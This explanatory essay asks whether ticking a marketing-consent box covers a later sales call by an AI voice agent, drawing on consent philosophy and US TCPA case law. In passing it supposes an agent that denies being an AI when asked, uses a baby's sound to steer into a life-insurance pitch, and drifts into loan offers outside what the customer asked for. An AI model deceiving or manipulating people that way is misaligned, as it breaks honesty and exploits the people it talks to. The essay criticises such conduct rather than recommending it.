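# Does consent given on a form cover a later conversation with an AI agent?

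## What does a person agree to on a form, and what changes when an AI agent follows it up?

By consenting, a person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them or be unlawful. Singh (2022) writes in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that consent can be all that separates a guest from an invader. People now give much of their consent on forms. Patients sign them before operations, and customers requesting a price tick boxes that often allow a company to phone them later.

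Until recently, the later call came from a salesperson or a recorded message. It may now come from an AI agent, meaning an AI system that holds an open-ended conversation with a person for a business or institution and decides what to say next. The insurance agency eHealth uses one to prescreen people who ring its call centre about Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). Harmony, a voice agent from the software firm monday.com, makes sales calls, replies in about 200 milliseconds and hands promising customers to human staff, according to *monday.com's Harmony voice AI lifted car broker's deals 9%, client says* (Rijo, 2026). The vendor AviaryAI offers insurers agents that ring existing policyholders about gaps in their cover.

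### What consent does

Consent is always to an act "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it. A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has permitted the doctor to touch him only as part of that examination. The philosopher Neil Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, adds that a person who consents keeps her rights and makes a limited exception to them. If she lends a friend her camera, she still owns it, and the friend has not gained permission to use her car.

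Consent has this effect only if it is valid, and the usual conditions are competence, information and voluntariness. Competence depends on the decision. In Manson's example, a woman with dementia may be able to decide whether a neighbour can come in but unable to decide about large sums of money or major surgery. Information means understanding enough of what matters, since nobody knows every fact about an act they permit. Voluntariness rules out coercion, and Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, also excludes consent obtained through undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. Singh also requires the person to be paying adequate attention, a condition that bears directly on tick boxes.

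Whether a consent is valid is a separate question from what it covers. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, distinguishes the conditions under which consent creates a permission from what determines the set of actions it permits. That set is the scope of the consent. Manson gives the example of a man who signs "B may take my prize motorbike" under threat of death. The words clearly specify what may be taken and by whom, but they permit nothing, because the threat makes the consent invalid. Consent can also be valid without covering what is done. If a patient validly consents to surgery on her ear, a surgeon who operates on her foot still wrongs her.

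Complaints about online forms often confuse whether consent was valid with what it covered. A customer who says "Nobody reads those boxes" is disputing validity, and if the customer is right, there is no consent to cover anything. A customer who says "That box was about car insurance" accepts that the consent was valid but disputes what it covered. If the company proves that the customer read every word, it has answered only the complaint about validity.

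People can also consent expressly, with words, a signature or a tick, or by implication, through conduct. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm gives implied consent, which philosophers often call tacit. Silence or conduct counts as consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, a point that critics of looser notions of consent make in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The convention about needles is old and well known, but it is doubtful that a comparable one exists yet for staying on the line with an AI agent.

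Blanket consent permits whatever the other party thinks fit. Bioethicists usually disapprove of it in medicine and prefer that patients decide as matters arise, though no consent can be specific about everything. A person can also revoke, or withdraw, consent already given. A patient who has agreed to a treatment many times can still refuse it, and research participants can leave a study at any point.

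### Maria's call

Maria, an invented customer, wants a car insurance quote. She fills in a web form and ticks a box accepting marketing calls, "including by artificial or prerecorded voice", from the company and its partners. Three days later an AI agent calls and gives her the quote. When it detects the sound of a baby, it brings up life insurance. It then asks about her income and debts and offers her a loan.

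Parts of this have already reached the US courts. Shelly Toledo sued the insurance comparison firm QuoteWizard over a prerecorded message that purported to follow up a request for a car insurance quote, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Proposed TCPA Class Action Against QuoteWizard* (2025). Another suit accuses a Michigan lender of using artificial-voice cold calls to pitch refinancing, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026). Both suits rest on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts automated and artificial-voice calls. Maria's case is harder because she ticked the box, while both suits allege that the people called had never consented.

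Her call tests the scope of that tick along four dimensions: who may act, on what subject, by what means and in what manner.

The question of *who* Maria agreed to deal with arises when the phone rings and again when the loan comes up. The box names the company and "its partners". If the insurer places the call and a separate lender supplies the money, Maria ends up dealing with a business she may never have heard of. Consent to deal with one business does not extend to another, so whether her consent covers the lender depends largely on whether "partners" was enough to identify it.

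She asked for the car quote, so the conversation changes subject when it turns to life insurance, and again when it turns to the loan. As written, the phrase "marketing calls" doesn't limit the subject, but everything else she filled in was about a car.

*Means* covers whether a recording, a human being or an AI makes the call. The voice Maria hears in the opening seconds is synthetic, but the box does mention artificial voices. The baby is a harder case, because the system that called Maria also processes sound from her home, including sound from people who never ticked anything, whereas a prerecorded message only plays. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on such bystanders.

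That leaves *manner*, which can be informing, selling, probing or persuading. Reading out a quote is informing, asking about income and debts is probing, and using a baby to open a life insurance pitch is persuading. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) presents a test of AI selling skill in financial services and consumer goods, and treats selling as "asymmetric persuasion", in which the seller has to shift the attitude of someone who may resist. Maria could welcome the price and still object to being persuaded.

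Means and manner are easy to confuse because an artificial voice used to imply a fixed message. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports a study that separated the two. Participants agreed to talk to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but the researchers did not tell them which conversational strategies it would use. So people can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing what it is trying to do. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, then debriefed everyone and let them withdraw, but Maria's caller has arranged no debriefing.

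### How an agent differs from a recording

A recording is complete before anyone hears it, so the company could have printed its full text beside the tick box for Maria to read before agreeing. It could not do this for an agent, because the text of what the agent will say does not exist yet when she ticks the box.

The telesales agent in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) follows a playbook but composes its actual words live. Its developers, who work for a company in the business, sampled about 1,000 recorded calls and based the playbook on the best of them. The playbook contains a role, a goal, the stages of a call from opening to close, tactics for common objections, and slots for facts such as how long the customer has been with the company. The system in *AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues,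 2025) adapts its replies even more closely to the listener. At every turn, it classifies the state of the conversation, fetches a matching template from a library drawn from successful past sales, and rebuilds the agent's instructions around that template. If a system like this called Maria, her own answers would help select the next sales tactic.

The agent also keeps its goal from one turn to the next, and developers adjust how hard it pursues that goal. The first version built by Kaewtawee and colleagues sometimes failed to press for an appointment, so they added an instruction that booking one was the primary aim. They also softened an instruction stressing politeness after finding that the agent gave way to the other speaker too often. After these changes and some light fine-tuning, its scores for objection handling and sales drive rose by roughly 20%. Seven evaluators scored staged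 calls blind, and the 2025 model used has since fallen well behind newer ones. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025), about an agent that haggles over prices with hotel managers, likewise treats over-apologising and over-accommodating as customer-service habits that a sales agent should avoid.

A company can therefore change an agent's manner after the customer has signed. If it had made a revision like this one in the three days between Maria ticking the box and her call, the agent would have been pushier even though the form was the same.

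The same playbook barred the agent from discussing anything outside the product. Drift, the movement of a conversation beyond the scope of the consent under which it began, therefore depends on the agent's instructions. In Maria's case, someone either gave the agent life insurance and loans to sell or neglected to rule them out.

### How an agent differs from a human caller

An AI agent differs from a human salesperson in its scale, its memory and how uniformly a company can optimise it. The salesperson shares the traits described above, since they also improvise, pursue a goal and notice a baby.

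The best figures on scale come from web chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent, run by the company that makes it. The trial randomised 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites. On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with Javo went on to buy, book or enquire, against 11.20% of those who engaged with a person. Javo's cost per conversation was 1.8% of the human cost. These are the company's own results, and people may behave differently on the phone than in typed chat. But if the cost ratio is similar for voice, it would change which calls companies make. Few insurers would pay a person to spend twenty minutes discussing debts with someone who wanted a car quote, but many might pay for an agent to do it at about a fiftieth of the cost.

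An AI agent's memory differs from a human seller's in degree. Call centres keep notes on customers, and a good seller reads them. An agent can use the customer's profile and the whole conversation so far each time it replies, and it can do so for every customer at once.

Uniform optimisation is perhaps the least familiar of these. Tannenbaum trained Javo partly on 190,000 pairs of seller's turns from matched points in real conversations. In each pair, one turn had preceded progress towards a sale and the other a stall or an exit, and training pushed the model towards the one that preceded progress. Some human salespeople are tired or shy, or feel sorry for a new mother and let her go, but a single trained model carries the same learned preference into every call. There are limits to this, since Javo's training also taught it to admit to being an AI and to fetch a human on request. AI systems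 have also beaten expert human persuaders in written conversation (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

### Three possible answers

One answer is that Maria's consent covers the whole call. She accepted marketing calls by artificial voice from the company and its partners, every step of the call fits those words, and she was free to hang up. She did not know what the agent would say, but people often consent without knowing the details. Manson points out that someone can lend a car without knowing the borrower's route, and that the borrower need not call her at each junction. A human telemarketer with the same permission could have heard the baby and brought up life insurance. Kaewtawee and colleagues remark that their agent's instructions would serve as a training manual for human staff. If a person could follow that manual with Maria's consent, we need a further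 argument to show that a machine could not.

The opposite view is that the consent does not cover this call at all. A person who agrees to an "artificial or prerecorded voice" expects a message, but Maria got a call from a system that listens and steers the conversation. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes specificity, foreseeability and reversibility, and that generative AI disrupts all three. Its argument is about personal data and only partly applies here. When Maria ticked the box, nobody could have specified or foreseen the content of the call. She could end the call at any moment, but she could not take back the facts about her debts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* has a similar example, in which an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant keeps the address.

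If unpredictable wording were enough to invalidate consent, no one could consent to a call from a human being either. Defenders of this answer therefore have to explain why the listening, the scale or the optimisation changes the kind of act that Maria permitted.

The consent may also cover only part of the call. It covers the quote and probably not the loan, and the steps between are open to argument on each dimension. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an AI agent called Liv that took part in nine group chats, drew a similar line. It concluded that consent to the agent's presence did not extend to processing what members wrote, and the researchers went back to ask about three specific uses of the messages. A partial answer also fits the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for medicine, that the need for robust consent grows with the risk of the act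 and with the conflict of interest of whoever performs it. On that view, ticking a box may be enough consent for hearing a price but far too little for a loan.

Its drawback is that someone has to decide where the permission ended. The researchers studying Liv could stop and send participants a list of uses to approve. Maria's call moved from the quote to the loan without a break, and the wording of her box doesn't show where her permission ended.

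## What decides how far a consent reaches?

The words beside Maria's box don't settle whether her consent covers the loan, and most consents leave something open. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house without saying whether the friend can bring her partner or her dog. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer depends on what the owner intended, what she managed to communicate, or what the friend's evidence supports. These views usually give the same answer in everyday cases, but they often give different answers for a form like Maria's.

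### What Maria intended

On the intention account, a consent covers only what the person giving it meant to permit. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, defended this view by arguing that our rights over our bodies and belongings give us control over what other people may do with them. If a consent covered acts that its giver never meant to allow, she would lose some of that control. Similarly, a promise seems to bind people only to what they thought they were promising. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude and can make an act permissible without being communicated.

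The intention doesn't have to be detailed. A customer who lets a hairdresser cut her hair hasn't pictured each snip. She permits countless sequences of snips, but she doesn't permit the hairdresser to stroke her hand. An intention can also have limits the person never considered. In Dougherty's example, someone who agrees to a friend bringing a dog round doesn't intend to admit a rabid dog, even if she never thought about rabies.

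This helps Maria. She probably wasn't thinking about loans when she ticked the box, but she plausibly meant to allow calls about car insurance and not much else. But it may help her too much. If she only meant to get past the page to her quote, it is hard to find any intention about later calls, and the company may lack permission even to ring her with the price.

The hardest case for the intention account is a mistake about what is being consented to. In Woodard's version, the owner of the summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador, and she privately wants no Labradors in the house. Most people would say the friend may bring the Labrador anyway, because what the owner said counts for more than what she privately meant. Woodard points out that defenders of the account can reply that the owner didn't consent to the Labrador but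 the friend is blameless for thinking she did. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't much help a company that has only a record of ticked boxes. Two customers could tick the same box on the same page, one happy to hear about loans and the other not, and the company couldn't tell which had given it permission.

### What the form got across

On the communication account, the other party must also have understood her consent. The argument is again about control, here over other people's behaviour. If they do not act *because* she consented, her consent has not controlled what they do.

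*Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, by the philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, explains what shared understanding consent requires. Suppose a doctor asks "May I draw your blood?" and the patient, who knows that she paints, thinks she wants to sketch it. His "yes" does not permit her to use a needle. Bromwich and Millum draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. When the doctor says "needle", both she and the patient know she means a medical needle and not a gramophone needle. Their shared understanding is the overlap between what the person asking meant to convey and what the listener took her to mean.

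Two people can understand each other without picturing the same thing. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, she has told him where she is even if he imagines a red Corvette and the car is a white Mini. Vincent's case is harder. He agrees to have a needle put in his arm for a muscle biopsy, imagining the thin kind used for blood samples. The biopsy needle is much wider, and he would have refused if he had known, but he passed up the chance to look at it. Both are medical needles, so whether he and the doctor understood each other depends on how specific their conversation needed to be about the type of needle.

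On this account, Maria's tick covers only what she and the company both understood by "marketing calls". The company may have meant calls about anything that it or its partners sell, but Maria was on a page about car insurance and probably took the phrase to mean calls about that. Her tick therefore covers the quote but not the life insurance or the loan. Vincent could have asked his doctor a question, but Maria had only a web page, and nobody was there to notice that she had read the phrase more narrowly than the company did.

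The account's weak point is its requirement that the other side understand. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, describes a neighbour who is asked whether someone can use his back yard. He says yes just as a train goes by, and the person asking can't hear him. Ichikawa thinks the neighbour has still consented. Someone who then used the yard without checking would be careless about the neighbour's rights but would not be trespassing.

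The requirement looks even worse when someone withdraws consent. Dougherty describes a head of department who ends meetings with a phrase meant to send visitors away. As a prank, colleagues have told a new arrival that the phrase is an invitation to stay and admire the bookshelves. When the head says it, the new arrival's permission to be in the office ends, even though he doesn't know it. Ichikawa finds the story contrived but accepts the conclusion. A similar misunderstanding is much easier to imagine with a voice agent. If Maria says "please stop calling me" and the company's speech recognition software garbles it, it would be very odd if that error let the company keep its permission to call.

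### What the company's evidence supports

Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent* (2021), replaces the 2013 view. It holds that an act falls within the scope of a person's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending her words or conduct to apply to that act. Her actual intention does not decide the matter. The evidence must support that interpretation both as it stands and when combined with whatever the other party would have learned by making the enquiries they ought to make. Dougherty calls this the Due Diligence Principle. In an earlier essay, *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty had argued for a duty to investigate whether a sexual partner is willing. The book makes a duty of this kind part of what determines the scope of consent in general.

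Conventions, past dealings and knowledge of the person consenting can all count as evidence of what she meant, provided that both sides must reasonably accept that they are relevant. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

The main argument for this account starts from the fact that people who act on someone's consent can cite it to justify themselves to that person. The friend with the Labrador can say "You told me to bring my dog", and the owner has no good answer. She could not justify bringing six dogs that way.

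The company's evidence about Maria is a page about cars, a request for a quote, a broad phrase and a tick. That is enough for the quote but weak for the loan, where a misunderstanding could cost her a good deal. The second test makes the company's case harder. A caller who is already on the line can ask Maria in a few seconds whether she wants to hear about life insurance, so it is difficult to argue that the company had no duty to ask. On Dougherty's account, then, even the life insurance pitch probably falls outside her consent until she has answered.

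Ichikawa objects that this account lets evidence create consent. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor's evidence is at first too weak for this to count as consent. On this account, the patient has consented once the doctor learns more about how he speaks and which medical terms he knows, although he has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa also imagines a doctor with a foreign degree working in a xenophobic area. Before operating, she would need evidence that each patient was willing to have a foreign-trained doctor. Without it, the operation would be an assault, even on a patient who had no such prejudice. Ichikawa would rather separate what the person consented to from whether the other party took enough care to find out.

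Woodard worries that the account is very hard to use. Philosophers stipulate the facts of their examples, while people in a real dispute disagree about the facts and about which evidence it is reasonable to rely on. Maria would point to the page about cars, the company would point to the words "marketing calls", and Dougherty's principle includes no method for weighing one against the other.

The three accounts differ about Maria only when her thoughts, the message and the evidence don't match. The table shows the loan pitch with different versions of the form.

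| Does her tick cover the loan pitch? | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page mentions only cars, and Maria thinks only of cars | No | No | No |
| The page mentions only cars, but Maria privately means to allow calls about loans too | Yes | Yes, if the company took her tick that way | No |
| A large heading reads "Car, life and loan offers", but Maria misses it and thinks only of cars | No | No | Yes |

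The last row supports the evidence account. If a company states its terms plainly, it should be able to rely on a ticked box, and a customer who overlooks a large heading has little ground for complaint. The same may not hold for a sentence in small print. The middle row is harder for that account, because Maria wanted to allow the call and the company still lacked permission. Ichikawa's separation of the two questions handles this case better, because we can say that Maria did consent and that the company was reckless to assume so. On either view, the company should have asked before it raised the loan.

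### Why the description matters

All three accounts depend on how we describe what Maria permitted. Her consent covers the whole conversation if she agreed to "receiving a marketing call", but very little of it if she agreed to "hearing a price for car insurance".

Any act can be described in indefinitely many ways. A blood test can be described as "doing something to someone's body" or as moving a steel tube in a certain direction at a certain speed. Consent to an act under a general description does not extend to every specific way of doing it. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa, 2021) gives the example of a householder who lets visitors in to inspect the windows. She consented to their entering her home, but if they come back in the middle of the night and walk in, they enter without her consent.

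People rarely spell out the description they have in mind. Tilton and Ichikawa think that social convention fills in the rest, unless the person says otherwise. A woman who says yes to a kiss on her doorstep after a first date has agreed to a kiss on the lips and perhaps a hand on her face, though nobody mentioned either, but not to being touched wherever her date likes. But conventions change, and where they are unsettled, Tilton and Ichikawa think there may be no definite answer to what a plain "yes" includes.

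*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* instead holds that the right description is the one that picks out how the rights and duties between the two people change. A patient needs to know that a needle will go into his arm, because he has a right that nobody put one there, but he doesn't need to know the needle's speed, because he has no separate right concerning it.

### Consent as a waiver

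Manson and O'Neill argue in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007) that a person who consents waives certain obligations, prohibitions or rights "in controlled and specific ways". A patient who agrees to an operation waives the usual prohibition on cutting her open, but only for the surgeon and for the purpose of the operation. The surgeon still may not lie to her, gossip about her or steal from her. So to find out what a consent covers, we can list the norms that an act would otherwise breach and ask which of them the person waived, and for what purpose.

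Maria waived the norm against calling people with an artificial voice without their consent. Asking about her debts conflicts with a norm against prying, and using the sound of her baby conflicts with one about privacy at home. It is hard to see how ticking "marketing calls" on a car insurance page waived those norms too.

This is also why "consent to whatever the agent says" looks suspect. It identifies no norm or purpose. Taken literally, it would waive every norm a person can breach by talking, including the ones against lying, bullying and betraying a confidence. A waiver like that is neither controlled nor specific. But Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A waiver can leave the agent's exact words open as long as it is clear which norms still apply.

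The waiver account makes it harder for Maria to object to the change of subject itself, because most talk needs no consent. Someone who mentions life insurance to a stranger at a bus stop breaches no norm, so the stranger has nothing to waive. Maria would have to show that changing the subject did breach a norm. Her best candidate is probably a norm against getting access to a person for one purpose and then using it for another. Many people would accept such a norm, but it is much less firmly established than the one against cutting people open.

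### Can "it was an AI" be a deal-breaker?

Suppose Maria says that she would not have ticked the box if she had known that an AI would call. She could draw an argument from Dougherty's 2013 paper, although it is about people who lie to get someone to have sex with them. The paper defines a deal-breaker as a feature that would have made the other person refuse, all things considered, had she known about it. Dougherty argues that deception about a deal-breaker invalidates consent, and gives the example of a friend, Aisha, who wants to leave her dog in his flat. He loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that the dog is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. Although he agreed to let a dog in, he did not consent to her leaving the Chihuahua there.

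The paper's deeper explanation relies on the intention account. People intend to permit a limited range of things, and a deal-breaker lies outside that range even if they never thought of it. So it no longer matters whether anybody lied. In one example, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepted that Courtney had not validly consented, but added that Candace was blameless because she had no way of knowing.

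Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, reject this view. They point out that near strangers almost always differ in some way that one of them would consider a deal-breaker, such as how the other voted or what he watches on television. If any such fact defeated consent, two people would have to question each other for an hour before having sex. The view would also count many ordinary regrets as violations, since people often learn afterwards of something that would have changed their minds. Bromwich and Millum still think that lies about deal-breakers defeat consent, but they argue that this is because the liar controls the other person's decision, much as someone making a threat does. This requires the liar to have reason to think that the fact will decide the matter. On their account, Courtney's consent stands because Candace did not control her decision.

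Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, argues that deal-breakers vary in strength. Some lies only change a close decision, while others lead a person to do what she would never otherwise have done, and only the second kind has to invalidate consent. Bromwich and Millum are unconvinced, because it is little comfort to a deceived person that she almost wouldn't have minded. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, also defends treating some deceptions as less serious than others, and notes that a serious deception may be wrong for reasons unrelated to consent.

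Tilton and Ichikawa reject deal-breakers as the test. In one of their cases, a woman agrees to sex with a condom and her partner secretly removes it. She later finds that she doesn't mind, so the missing condom was not a deal-breaker for her, but he still did something she had not agreed to. They also show that someone may object to a fact only because she doesn't know the rest. Janet would refuse to sleep with a registered Republican, but she would not mind if she knew that he registers only to vote for the most liberal candidate in the primary. Maria's objection could be similar. She might object to "an AI will call you" but not to "an AI will call you, give you the price in a minute and pass you to a person if you ask".

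Whether talking to an AI invalidates a person's consent depends on how the AI came to be on the line. The clearest case is when the agent lies. Suppose Maria asks whether she is talking to a person and the agent says yes. Her question shows that the answer may matter to her. If the answer decides whether she stays on the line, then on Bromwich and Millum's account she has not validly consented to what follows.

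When nobody has lied to the person consenting, it helps to use Manson's distinction between an offer to a type of person and an offer to a particular person. A woman puts a sign in her yard offering free clothes to the homeless. Someone who takes them without being homeless wrongs her, because she offered them only to homeless people. Another time she leaves a parcel of clothes labelled for Bob, a well-paid professor whom she wrongly believes to be homeless. Bob may take the parcel, because she offered it to him, even though she did so on a false assumption. A customer who asks for "a call from one of our advisers" has arguably agreed only to a type of caller, and an AI is not of that type. If she just agrees to a call from the company and assumes that a human will make it, her position is closer to that of the woman who gave Bob the clothes.

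Tilton and Ichikawa would ask instead what a plain "yes, call me" means by convention. There may be no settled answer yet, which would leave the scope of such a consent indeterminate. But Maria's consent box mentioned artificial voices, so her complaint is weak if it is about the voice and stronger if it is about what the system behind the voice was doing.

### Can anyone consent to what they cannot foresee?

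If people cannot consent to what they cannot foresee, Maria's tick permitted nothing that the agent said, whatever the wording of the box.

This principle would rule out too many valid consents. The hairdresser's customer consents without foreseeing each snip. Patients in early drug trials consent to substances whose effects the trial exists to discover, and a person can consent to sex for the first time without knowing what it will be like. Tilton and Ichikawa repeat a case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto, in which a woman has sex knowing that there is a small chance of pregnancy, and becomes pregnant. She would have refused had she known the outcome, but she did consent to the risk. People can consent to a range of possibilities without knowing which one they will get, but they need some idea of the range.

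*Can AI be Consentful?*, by Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that with generative AI, people often don't know what they are consenting to. Pistilli and Trevelin call the first difficulty the scope problem, which is that someone who agrees to the use of her data cannot anticipate everything a system might make from it. A voice actor who records audiobooks could find a model giving financial advice or delivering hate speech in his voice. The temporality problem is that he can't properly withdraw his consent. Once his recordings have shaped a model, removing their influence is expensive and perhaps impossible, and the model's outputs may be used to train other models. They also describe an autonomy trap. Consent is supposed to express a person's control over her own life, but by consenting she may supply data to systems that later narrow her choices, such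 as algorithms that decide who gets credit.

Only part of this applies to a conversation. The voice actor is absent when the model speaks, and strangers hear the output. Maria hears each sentence as the agent says it and can object, so the scope problem is much less serious for the agent's *words*.

It remains just as strong for what the agent infers. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that the retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. One father discovered his teenage daughter's pregnancy after she began receiving adverts for baby products. An agent that hears a baby and starts discussing life insurance is drawing the same sort of inference, from a sound that Maria never offered as information. The temporality problem likewise applies to the recording of the call, which may be kept for years and used to train the next agent,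 but not to the conversation itself, which ends when she hangs up. The autonomy trap could arise within a single call if her answers about her debts determined which loans the agent then offered her.

One can also reply directly to the argument from unforeseeability that people validly agree to open-ended conversations all the time. Someone who joins an improvised scene doesn't know what the other actors will say. A patient starting psychotherapy can't predict what the therapist will ask or what she herself will say. Debaters accept that their opponents will try to win over the audience with arguments they haven't heard yet. But they all know what kind of activity it is and roughly where its limits lie, and they can leave. Similarly, participants who give broad consent in medical research agree to a described range of future studies without knowing which ones will take place.

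The psychotherapy example also shows the reply's limits. A therapist who used a session to sell the patient a loan would have gone well outside her consent, because she agreed to therapy and selling loans is a different kind of activity. Unpredictability can't explain why the loan falls outside her consent, since she couldn't have predicted his words in an ordinary session either.

Maria knew what kind of call to expect about her quote. "Marketing calls" also names a kind of activity, but the form set no limits on it, and marketing has no conventions as well established as those of therapy to set them. The company could have stated the limits itself, with a line such as "An AI agent will ring about your car insurance quote and will ask before raising anything else." Maria would then have known the kind of call and its limits, without the company having to predict what the agent would say.

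Maria could also hang up, which is easier than walking off a stage. But being able to hang up protects her only if she notices that the conversation has turned into something else. A therapy session has a fixed end, when the patient can decide whether to come back. Maria's call had no such point, and a company that wants the sale has little reason to add one.

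## When does consent to be called cover a later call?

US judges have worked on a narrower version of Maria's problem since the 1990s. They have to decide whether someone who gave a business a phone number thereby agreed to a later automated call. These disputes reach court because the TCPA makes many automated calls illegal without consent.

### What the Act forbids

With some exceptions, the Act forbids anyone to use an autodialler, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call a person without that person's "prior express consent". It therefore applies to Maria's call only if an AI agent's voice counts as artificial. Congress did not define "prior express consent", but it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone services, to write rules to implement the Act.

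In 2012 the FCC divided automated calls into two groups (Branch, 2025, *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC*). For informational calls, such as fraud alerts and notices of school closings, any express consent is enough. The FCC requires written consent for a call that includes or introduces an advertisement, or is meant to encourage a purchase. The customer has to sign an agreement that includes her number and a clear notice that she is accepting automated marketing. This agreement can be an online form.

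A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for her actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and the court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly. Few people would sue over one call, since the Act doesn't make a losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyers. But class actions combine thousands of calls. *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, mentions a jury award of about $925 million that an appeals court later threw out. The company also has to prove consent. So companies want permissions that are broad and easy to document, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for calls that fall outside them.

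### What the number was for

In a 1992 order, the FCC stated that people who "knowingly release their phone numbers" have in effect given permission to be called, unless they say otherwise. Courts have mostly rejected a literal reading, under which every phone number on a form would be blanket consent.

Robert Kolinek gave his mobile number to a Walgreens pharmacist in 2002. The pharmacist told him the shop might need it to verify his identity, according to Manatt's *District Court Finds Consent a Valid Defense to TCPA Claims*. Ten years later, he began receiving automated calls reminding him to refill his prescription. The trial judge at first dismissed his suit. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the judge looked to the Hobbs Act, which courts then read as requiring them to follow the FCC's interpretation. But Kennelly (2014), in *Kolinek v. Walgreen Co*, reversed that decision,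 reasoning that giving a number for one purpose is not permission to call for every purpose. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Walgreens had broken the law.

A federal appeals court reached a similar result that October in *Nigro v. Mercantile Adjustment Bureau*. Nigro had called an electricity company to disconnect his dead mother-in-law's supply, and gave a number when asked. He didn't know that her account was $68 overdue. A debt collector then called him repeatedly with an autodialler, and the court held that he had not consented, LexBlog reports. A 2008 FCC order treats a number as consent to debt calls only if the consumer gave it during the transaction that produced the debt, and Nigro gave his while closing someone else's account.

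The most influential of these cases is *Van Patten v. Vertical Fitness Group* (Gould, 2017). Bradley Van Patten joined a Gold's Gym in Wisconsin in 2009, gave his mobile number, and cancelled within three days. Three years later the gym changed its name, and he received two texts inviting him to "come back" for $9.99 a month. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the scope of a consumer's consent depends on the "transactional context" in which he gave it, and that the consent has to concern the same subject as the call or text. Van Patten lost because he had given his number to get a gym membership and the texts were about gym membership.

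This test leaves open how broadly to describe the subject. The texts fell within Van Patten's consent if the subject was gym membership, but arguably not if it was the membership he took out in 2009 and cancelled that week. Other judges have defined the subject more narrowly. In *Jacksen*, a woman gave a car dealership her number for "servicing and collection contacts" about a car she had bought, and five years later received marketing for a new one. The court held that this went beyond her consent. Judge Jon Tigar, applying *Van Patten*, refused to extend consent to other events at the same venue, according to Manatt's *Consent Limited by 'Transactional Context'*. Maria's case has the same difficulty, since a judge could describe her subject as "insurance" or as "car insurance".

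### Consent passed to another company

Jon Phelps gave his number to the health insurer Aetna when he enrolled. In 2024 he received four prerecorded calls from a different company, Signify Health, about "a valuable service that's included in your membership". He sued, pointing out that he had not ticked the box agreeing to prerecorded calls from Signify.

In *Phelps v. Signify Health* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruled against Phelps. The judge first found that the calls were on the right subject, because they concerned services under the plan for which Phelps had given his number. Phelps had left a box on the form unticked, but that box was about *additional* resources, so leaving it blank did not exclude calls about the plan he already had.

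The judge then asked whether consent given to Aetna extended to Signify. An agent in the legal sense acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and under its control, and the law treats the agent's calls as the principal's own. The main agreement stated that Signify was not Aetna's agent, but a later schedule required Signify to call members for Aetna under Aetna's control, and stated that the schedule prevailed in any conflict. Signify also argued that it didn't need to be an agent, and the judge disagreed.

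If Maria's insurer hires a technology firm to place its calls, *Phelps* suggests that her consent to hear from the insurer also covers that firm. But a lender that offers Maria its own loan is calling on its own behalf, so it has to rely on the words "and its partners".

### Service calls that also sell

Phelps also argued that Signify was really selling, because Aetna paid it according to how many people signed up. The judge considered this motive irrelevant to the scope of Phelps's consent.

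Motive and content can also affect which kind of consent a caller needs. The FCC's rule covers any call that "includes or introduces" an advertisement, so a company can't avoid it by opening with something useful. In *Chesbro v. Best Buy* (2012), the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning and treated automated calls about Best Buy's loyalty scheme as telemarketing. The calls reminded members about their reward certificates without naming a product to buy, but members could use the certificates only by shopping there again.

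The FCC's consent rule is less strict for health care messages than for telemarketing. In *Zani v. Rite Aid*, which Holland & Knight (2017) describe, a customer sued over an automated call from a pharmacy chain. The court applied the health care rule, which does not require written consent. Because that rule is an exception to the telemarketing rule, evidence that Rite Aid wanted to attract business made no difference.

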